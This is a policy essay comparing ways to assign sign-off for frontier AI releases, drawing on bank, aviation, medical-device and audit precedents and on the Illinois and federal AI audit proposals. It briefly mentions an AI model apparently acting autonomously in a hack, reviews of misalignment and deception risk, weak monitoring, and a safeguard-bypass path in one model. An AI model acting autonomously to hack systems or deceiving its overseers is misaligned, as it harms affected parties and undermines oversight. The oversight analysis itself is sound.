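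The closest case to an AI release is that of TSB, a bank that moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers couldn't reach their money. Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, had relied on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready without checking them well enough. In 2023 the regulator fined him £81,620. The bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines. A company that builds a product on someone else's model faces the same temptation to rely on the supplier's assurances without checking them well enough.

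The evidence that the regime has improved conduct overall is weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms have good reasons to say this to their regulator. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators rarely enforce it. The clearest benefit is that when something goes wrong, everyone already knows who was responsible for it.

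In the Law Gazette, Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman want to model AI regulation on British financial regulation. They would regulate everyone paid to develop AI systems, based on the work they do rather than their job titles or degrees. The same approach would cover far fewer people if it applied only to those who approve releases. It would still require a regulator that knows what reasonable steps look like for a frontier model, and no American regulator has that job yet.

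### The people who gain most

The case for executives as signers rests mainly on their power to delay a launch, pay for more tests or stop training. No adviser or outside examiner could have ordered all the steps OpenAI took after the hack. In August 2026, it paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. It also tightened its test environments and its models' network access, and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

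The New York Times then reported, according to Duball's summary, that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the hack and that executives ignored them. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI's August measures addressed several of the weaknesses behind the hack, but they came after it. Leaked emails rarely give a full picture of what executives knew, and some warnings in any large company turn out to be wrong. Still, if the report is accurate, executives who could have acted on the warning chose to speed up testing instead.

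That choice is unsurprising given their financial position. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a company worth $500 billion, and releasing a model on time will raise the company's value by 2%. The executive's stake gains $100 million. If the release violates SB 53 once, the company can be fined at most $1 million, and the executive's share of that is $10,000.

A catastrophe would cost the executive far more, perhaps the entire $5 billion holding. But an executive who cared only about money would still release the model if the chance of catastrophe was below about 2%, because a 2% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. The public would bear most of the harm, and few people would accept those odds. Most executives care about more than money, and several have publicly called for slower development, but a sign-off shouldn't depend on the executive's motives.

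Lawsuits may change the calculation slightly. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer fraud law and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. But the company would again pay any damages.

A law could instead require the chief executive to sign a short statement before each major release or large internal deployment, with a personal penalty for signing it carelessly. The executive would certify that:

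1. they have read the safety evidence and the advisers' recommendation;
2. they have answered every serious staff warning in writing;
3. the safeguards described in the evidence are working;
4. the independent board committee has received all of this and has had time to object.

The requirement to answer warnings matters most, given the reports about OpenAI. An unanswered warning would make the statement false, though an executive could still disagree with the engineer who raised it.

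An AI executive could use Scrushy's defence and claim that the safety staff had hidden the problem. To prevent this, the heads of testing and security should first sign for their own areas, as managers at many public companies do before the chief executive certifies the accounts. A chief executive who received a written refusal from the head of testing could still release the model, but couldn't later claim not to have known about the problem.

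## Independent examiners as the signers

The heads of testing and security, and the chief executive who signs after them, all work for the developer. An outside examiner owns no part of the company and gains nothing directly when a model is released on time, which makes examiners attractive as signers. But developers usually choose and pay them, and people use the word "audit" for several different kinds of examination.

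### Three things an examiner can attest

An examiner can attest that a company followed its own rules, that those rules are adequate, or that the system passed certain tests. Suppose a company's frontier AI framework requires staff to ask each new model 200 questions about growing and spreading a dangerous virus. If the model answers at least 80% correctly, the company must add extra safeguards. The latest model scores 70%, so the company releases it without them.

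An examiner checking compliance would confirm that staff tested the version the company released, recorded the score correctly and applied the 80% rule. An examiner judging adequacy would ask why the threshold is 80%, since a model that is right 70% of the time might already be a great help to an amateur. An examiner testing the system would put the questions to the model directly, perhaps with better instructions and access to a search engine, and might get 85%. A score on 200 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. In that case, the company would have passed the compliance check with a model that exceeded the company's own limit.

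An examiner who issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organization complies with the standard. Under UL 4600, the manufacturer proposes its own measure of "safe enough", so the required independent assessor has to judge adequacy. A laboratory that runs the braking test in UN Regulation No. 152 attests to a test result, as Apollo Research does when it tests a model for deception.

### The Illinois audit

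Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same companies that face the strictest rules under California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

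The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

This is mainly an attestation of compliance. The developer with the 80% rule would probably get a clean report, because the Act requires companies to define thresholds but doesn't set any. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including how it has empowered the senior staff who carry out the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls". An auditor who read the term broadly could report that the head of testing had no power to delay a release, which would be more useful than confirming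 that the company had completed the required paperwork.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

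Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

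Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act contains no penalty for a careless auditor.

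### A profession that does not exist

James and Chase Malackowski, founders of a company that sells AI assurance, write in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". It creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. The large accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. The specialist laboratories understand the models, but they mostly run tests, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit.

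The writers have a commercial interest in a new profession, and they overstate their case when they claim that the Act forbids those research relationships. It forbids a financial interest, and an unpaid collaboration may not count as one. Their main complaint is still fair. Unlike an accountant, who can lose a licence for signing a careless audit of a public company, an AI auditor may not be licensed at all.

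NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, used a similar argument to oppose the bill. It told legislators that companies can't hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards", and that the result would be theatre. It proposed removing the audit, or first commissioning a study of whether enough qualified people could exist. Some of its other complaints, such as that "unreasonable" risk was undefined, concern wording that isn't in the final Act.

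NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the argument weak, partly because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. Demand for auditors should also come sooner, since the companies that signed the White House commitment are due to hire them by 31 December 2026. A legal requirement gives people a reason to train for work that hardly exists yet. No law required software engineers to take the American licensing exam, and few people took it. In Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, lawyers suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one, which would also give the auditors practice.

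The Malackowskis cite Chicago's grain trade as a precedent. In the nineteenth century the city's Board of Trade defined grades of grain and had inspectors check each load, so buyers no longer had to trust the seller. Loads of the same grade were alike in ways that mattered to buyers, but two developers with clean Illinois audits may have followed frameworks with very different limits, so the audits alone won't show which company is safer.

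### Britain's plan for qualifying assurers

The British government has started with the people who examine AI systems. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms make up a small part of that market, and customers have trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

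According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the department considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual assurers, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start with individuals and leave the other two for later. One reason to wait before accrediting firms, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, is that the technical standards to judge them against are still few and narrow.

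UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is already developing a scheme to accredit firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation can show that a firm is competent to check a management system, but it is little help in finding someone who can test a frontier model for deception.

A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began the work on individuals in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills different roles need, and a map of the information assurers must get from their clients. A certification scheme may follow.

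The British plan sensibly defines the skills before creating a qualification to test them. But it is slow and voluntary, and it covers assurance for every kind of AI, from hiring tools to chatbots. Illinois, by contrast, requires the audit and leaves the qualification to others. It could use the British skills framework when it is ready. In Britain, few people may seek a certificate until a law or large customer demands one.

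### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the federal government decide who is qualified. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July. It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to license independent verification organisations (IVOs). The idea appeared earlier in a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would work there.

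The bill has two levels of examination. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the audit would check companies against more than their own promises. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an IVO.

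The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, both for released models and for those the developer uses internally. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the size and probability of each.

That is an odd test for a safety examiner, since an engineer who checks a beam doesn't have to decide whether the building is worth having. The test could also be very permissive. If a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. A model with a 4% chance of catastrophe would pass, though few people would board an aircraft with a 4% chance of crashing. The Under Secretary could make the assessments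 stricter through the regulations, but the definition sets no maximum probability.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and procedure for correcting faults. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Each IVO would therefore propose its own methods, and developers would choose among the licensed IVOs. Unless the minimum requirements are strict, a developer could look for the most lenient IVO.

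The developer would also pay the IVO. The bill bans making payment for compliance audits depend on the result, as Illinois does, but it has no equivalent clause for IVOs. It leaves their independence to regulations on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding.

An IVO that found a fault would report it to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it hard for the company to hide the fault. Reports would be due at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the fault, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

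Except in an emergency, the developer could apparently reject the IVO's advice. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or misrepresenting the response, but none for declining to make the recommended change. The regulations could still make some corrections compulsory.

An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The rule makes no exception for an IVO that worked carefully and missed something nobody could have found. Yet victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, not for harm caused by ordinary carelessness. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any private examiner. A fairer penalty would be to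 revoke an IVO's licence for carelessness, while giving it the right to show that its work was sound.

The bill has not become law, and unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if it passed this month, a developer might not have to hire an IVO until mid-2028, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules and developers would have a year from the first licence. The bill would also replace the Illinois audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democratic supporter of the bill, names the Illinois, California and New York laws as the kind the bill is meant to override.

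### Who pays the examiner

There is little good evidence on how much being paid by a client makes an auditor lenient. The best comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants.

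About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a clean audit report gave the regulator almost no information. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Out of 100 plants, 93 would have received a clean report, and at least 52 of those (56%) would have been breaking the limit, compared with 59% of all plants.

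Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at those that had polluted most. The drop in pollution matters more than the drop in false reports, because it shows that honest audits changed what the plants did.

The trial changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeat measurements. A second engineer can repeat a chimney reading in an hour, but not an AI audit. The Gujarat auditors were also cheap and numerous, whereas a firm that audits frontier developers would have a reputation to protect.

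The AI market may be worse in one respect, because it has so few clients. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $4.5 million. The ban on payments that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive to avoid criticism, because the developer can praise this year's auditor and still hire a different one next year.

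Illinois could adopt the Gujarat method with few administrative changes. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, and could collect audit fees the same way, then assign the auditors itself. With only a handful of qualified firms, a purely random choice might produce conflicts of interest, but an official could choose at random from the firms without conflicts. The FRONTIER Act has something close to Gujarat's repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Auditors would have good reason to be careful if they knew this happened regularly.

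### The breast implants that passed inspection

An honest examiner can still examine the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. To save money, it filled many of them with industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. For more than a decade, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified PIP under the EU's system for medical devices, in which private companies called notified bodies do the checking. The EU's AI Act gives similar bodies a role in approving some high-risk systems.

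TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and design documents. It announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The fraud came out in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures and French government inspectors visited the factory.

A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court later found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A newer EU regulation requires notified bodies to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years.

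The certificate mostly meant that PIP had the right procedures on paper, but patients and surgeons reasonably took it to mean that somebody had checked the implants. A clean Illinois audit could mislead people in the same way, because newspapers will probably report that a model "passed its safety audit" even though the auditor may never have run it.

Compliance auditors can reduce the risk by checking records that the company didn't prepare for them. For an AI developer, the equivalent of PIP's invoices might be the log of computing jobs, which would show whether a test ran for the reported eight hours or for ten minutes. An examiner should also choose some of the dates and models. The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, which could cover computing logs, but it doesn't mention surprise visits.

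### What METR could and could not conclude

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done more of this work than almost anyone. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write before answering. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

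In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

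A company could truthfully announce that an independent expert agreed with its conclusion without mentioning that the expert rejected much of the argument for it. This omission matters because models keep getting more capable. If the risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, the conclusion will no longer hold after the next big improvement, and the review provides little support for releasing a stronger model.

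The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They couldn't check the monitoring themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

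METR's access then improved considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". METR had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the danger that AI will speed up research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which an auditor checking compliance would need to know.

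The public, however, can check less of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have read it differently will not be able to see it.

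Readers therefore have to trust METR, but SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they shouldn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

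METR's published work is a partial answer. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. An examiner beholden to its client would be unlikely to write that. But past independence doesn't guarantee future independence, and Gyges is right that voluntary access is weakest when an examiner most needs it. The Illinois Act would help, since it gives auditors a legal right to the evidence and developers no veto over the report. Strict rules on friendships would be harder to apply, because so few people understand frontier models and most of them know each other.

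### Access, secrecy and cost

Developers have a serious reason to worry about giving outside examiners access. An examiner may see unreleased models, security weaknesses and training details, and a spy or careless employee on its staff could leak them. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against examination. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the company's premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. But an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because it would require security rules for IVOs to be "narrowly tailored" and would require the IVO to describe in its report any limit that affected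 its work.

Someone independent also needs to review redactions, because a developer that can black out whatever it calls a trade secret may be tempted to hide an embarrassing test result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could see an IVO's full report and decide within 30 days whether a redaction was justified. Illinois requires only that the developer describe and justify what it has removed.

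NetChoice argues that paying for audits would leave companies less money for research, including safety research, and would hurt start-ups most. But the annual audit applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so few start-ups would have to pay for one. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be about 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest. This is a real expense, but it is small compared with the cost of training frontier models.

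The same figures show a weakness in the law. A company that skipped the $5 million audit would face a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. If it cared only about money, it might prefer to pay the penalty. Large companies also want to protect their reputations and avoid angering an attorney general, so most will probably comply, but a fine should exceed the cost of complying. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day could exceed the cost of the audit within a week.

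### An opinion without a veto

None of these examiners can stop a release on their own authority.

| Examination | Main thing attested | Who chooses the examiner | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Compliance | Developer | Redacted report published; attorney general may sue |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Compliance | Developer | Redacted report published; attorney general may sue |
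| FRONTIER Act IVO | Adequacy | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer must respond; Secretary may suspend the model in an emergency |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Adequacy of the company's argument | Developer | METR publishes, subject to redactions |

Timing also limits what an examiner can achieve. An annual audit or a six-monthly report may arrive after a company has released several models, and METR's October review covered the situation in July. A building inspector checks the steel before concrete covers it. To do the same, an AI examiner would need the test results, and time to repeat some of the tests, before each major release or large internal deployment.

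Legislators could require a signed opinion at that point. The examiner would state separately which tests they had repeated, whether the company had followed its framework, and whether they considered the safeguards adequate. The chief executive would have to read the opinion before deciding.

Making the release depend on a favourable opinion would give examiners real power, but it would also give a developer facing a delay worth billions a strong reason to find a more agreeable firm. After a few such cases, the remaining firms would know that they were expected to give favourable opinions. Virginia avoids this problem when it lets private inspectors check a building. The inspectors send their reports to the building official, who can reject the reports and whom the local government can't dismiss without cause.

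## Government approval before release

Government approval here means permission that a company must get from a public authority before it can lawfully release a product. A building official in Virginia, for example, can refuse a permit, and building without one is unlawful. Nobody in the United States has a comparable power over the release of a frontier model. A review produces an opinion, and the company can go ahead even if the opinion is unfavourable. Governments carry out reviews as well as grant approvals, so officials may have tested a model without approving it.

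### How an airliner gets its certificate

In the United States, a new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued a type certificate for its design. The process usually takes several years:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA decides which rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of application, plus special conditions for anything they didn't foresee.
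2. The two sides agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. For software, this usually means following DO-178C.
3. The manufacturer does the work, and the FAA makes a formal finding on each rule.
4. FAA pilots fly the aircraft.
5. The manufacturer certifies in writing that the design complies, and the FAA issues the certificate if it agrees.

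Some of the rules are simple but hard to meet. For an airliner with more than 44 seats, the manufacturer must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. In 2006 Airbus got 873 people out of an A380 in 78 seconds.

The type certificate covers only the design. The factory needs its own approval, and so does each aircraft it builds. Even a prototype needs an experimental certificate before its first flight, so the FAA has some control long before the aircraft carries paying passengers.

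The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. US law therefore lets the agency delegate findings to private individuals and companies. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA, and their findings count as the FAA's. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in this unit. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

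### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to raise the nose in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit, according to the US transport department's inspector general. The delegated work eventually included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

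Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS much more powerful. The original design moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air and could activate repeatedly. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing also got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

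A House committee that investigated the MAX reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it to the agency, and no rule clearly required them to.

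In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so two days later.

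Boeing's unit had the expertise and the evidence, but its members worked for a company that wanted the MAX in service quickly. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA could refuse a certificate, but the FAA staff who needed to know about the new MCAS didn't know about it.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose any system that can move the controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must now check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a critical new feature. It also approves new members of a company's unit individually, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a penalty. The law still lets the FAA delegate findings to manufacturers. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that, despite these changes, the structure of Boeing's unit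 left room for interference and retaliation.

An AI authority would be tempted to delegate assessment work to developers, as the FAA did with Boeing. If it does, developers should have to report every important change to a model's abilities or safeguards after the first assessment. The version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, that Boeing first described to the FAA would have been much less dangerous than the version it put into service.

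### Medical AI and changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already decides whether companies can sell AI systems that diagnose disease. The riskiest devices need "premarket approval", which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use a third route, called De Novo. All three count as approval here because selling the device without it is unlawful. The maker also signs a statement that a 510(k) application is truthful and omits nothing material.

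In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 819 patients at ordinary clinics. It identified 173 of the 198 patients who had the disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). The pass marks, fixed in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. With only 198 diseased patients, the margin of error on the first result was about five percentage points, so the true rate could have been below the pass mark. The trial still gave the regulator a measured limit for one product with one use, which the general AI standards don't provide.

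Later devices often faced an easier test. Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020 and found that 126 had been studied only on past data. Under the 510(k) process, a maker compares its device with an existing one, so any weakness in the existing device carries over to the new one. The value of an approval depends on the evidence the authority demands, and the FDA has often accepted less than a hospital would want to see.

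Updates used to be a problem because a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. A company that retrained a model every few months would have spent much of its time waiting for approval. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan must describe the intended changes, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and what risks they create.

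Suppose a company sells a tumour detector that works on images from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow retraining for a third brand if the new version finds at least 92% of tumours in 1,000 scans not used in training and does no worse than before on the original brands. If the new version passes, the company can release it without returning to the FDA. If it finds only 90%, the company has to keep the old version on sale. Using the detector on children would be outside the plan and need a new submission.

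This is the best existing answer to the complaint that approval can't keep up with AI. It works because the maker can say in advance what will change and what result would be acceptable. A frontier developer often can't, because a new general-purpose model may have abilities nobody planned. The FDA also approves a device for a stated medical use, so a general-purpose chatbot that its developer doesn't market for diagnosis or treatment can usually go on sale without clearance, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

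### Who assesses high-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act bans the sale of a high-risk system that hasn't been through a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that it meets the law. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most of these systems. Others must be assessed by a notified body, the type of outside organization that certified the defective PIP breast implants.

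| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit or critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body |

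If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority assesses it instead of a notified body. The delay to the European standards matters a good deal for other biometric systems, because their providers must use a notified body when there is no finished standard to follow.

The hospital triage assistant may fall under two sets of rules. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the provider of a system in that part of the list can normally assess it alone. But software that informs treatment decisions is usually also a medical device, and medical device law would probably require an outside assessor, known as a notified body. A company selling a tool that rejects job applicants would not need an outside assessor.

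Whichever route applies, the provider must draw up a signed EU declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years. The declaration gives the signer's name and position and states that the provider alone is responsible for issuing it. The signer doesn't have to be an engineer or a senior executive, and the Act sets no personal penalty for signing carelessly. A notified body's certificate supports the declaration but doesn't replace it.

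The EU therefore relies mainly on companies' own sign-off, backed by authorities that can investigate later and order a product off the market. The Act limits outside assessment at first because, according to its preamble, existing certifiers have little experience with these systems. That makes sense for a new field, but it means a faulty hiring tool can reject thousands of people before any outsider looks at it. Under the Act, as under the FDA's change plan, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider specified it during the original one and documented it.

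General-purpose models need no prior approval either. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures, including restricting or recalling a model. Martino Lena objects that developers still largely decide what counts as a good evaluation and when to stop testing. An official with full access to the evidence may therefore still be judging it by the company's criteria.

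### The voluntary US review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a voluntary review of frontier models. Officials are to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. An earlier draft, which Trump decided not to sign, allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

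The administration completed the detailed framework in August but showed it only to selected companies. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework apparently isn't. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

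Most of what is known comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. During the review, the developer is supposed to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a secure environment and log who uses it.

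Formally, the review can't delay a release, because Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. But two episodes in June, before the framework was complete, show what the government can do by other means.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States, and Anthropic took the models offline. The government had tested Fable 5 before its launch, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow potential way around the model's safeguards, and it didn't think this justified a recall. Fortune (2026) reports that access returned after about two weeks, once the government had worked with the company on security.

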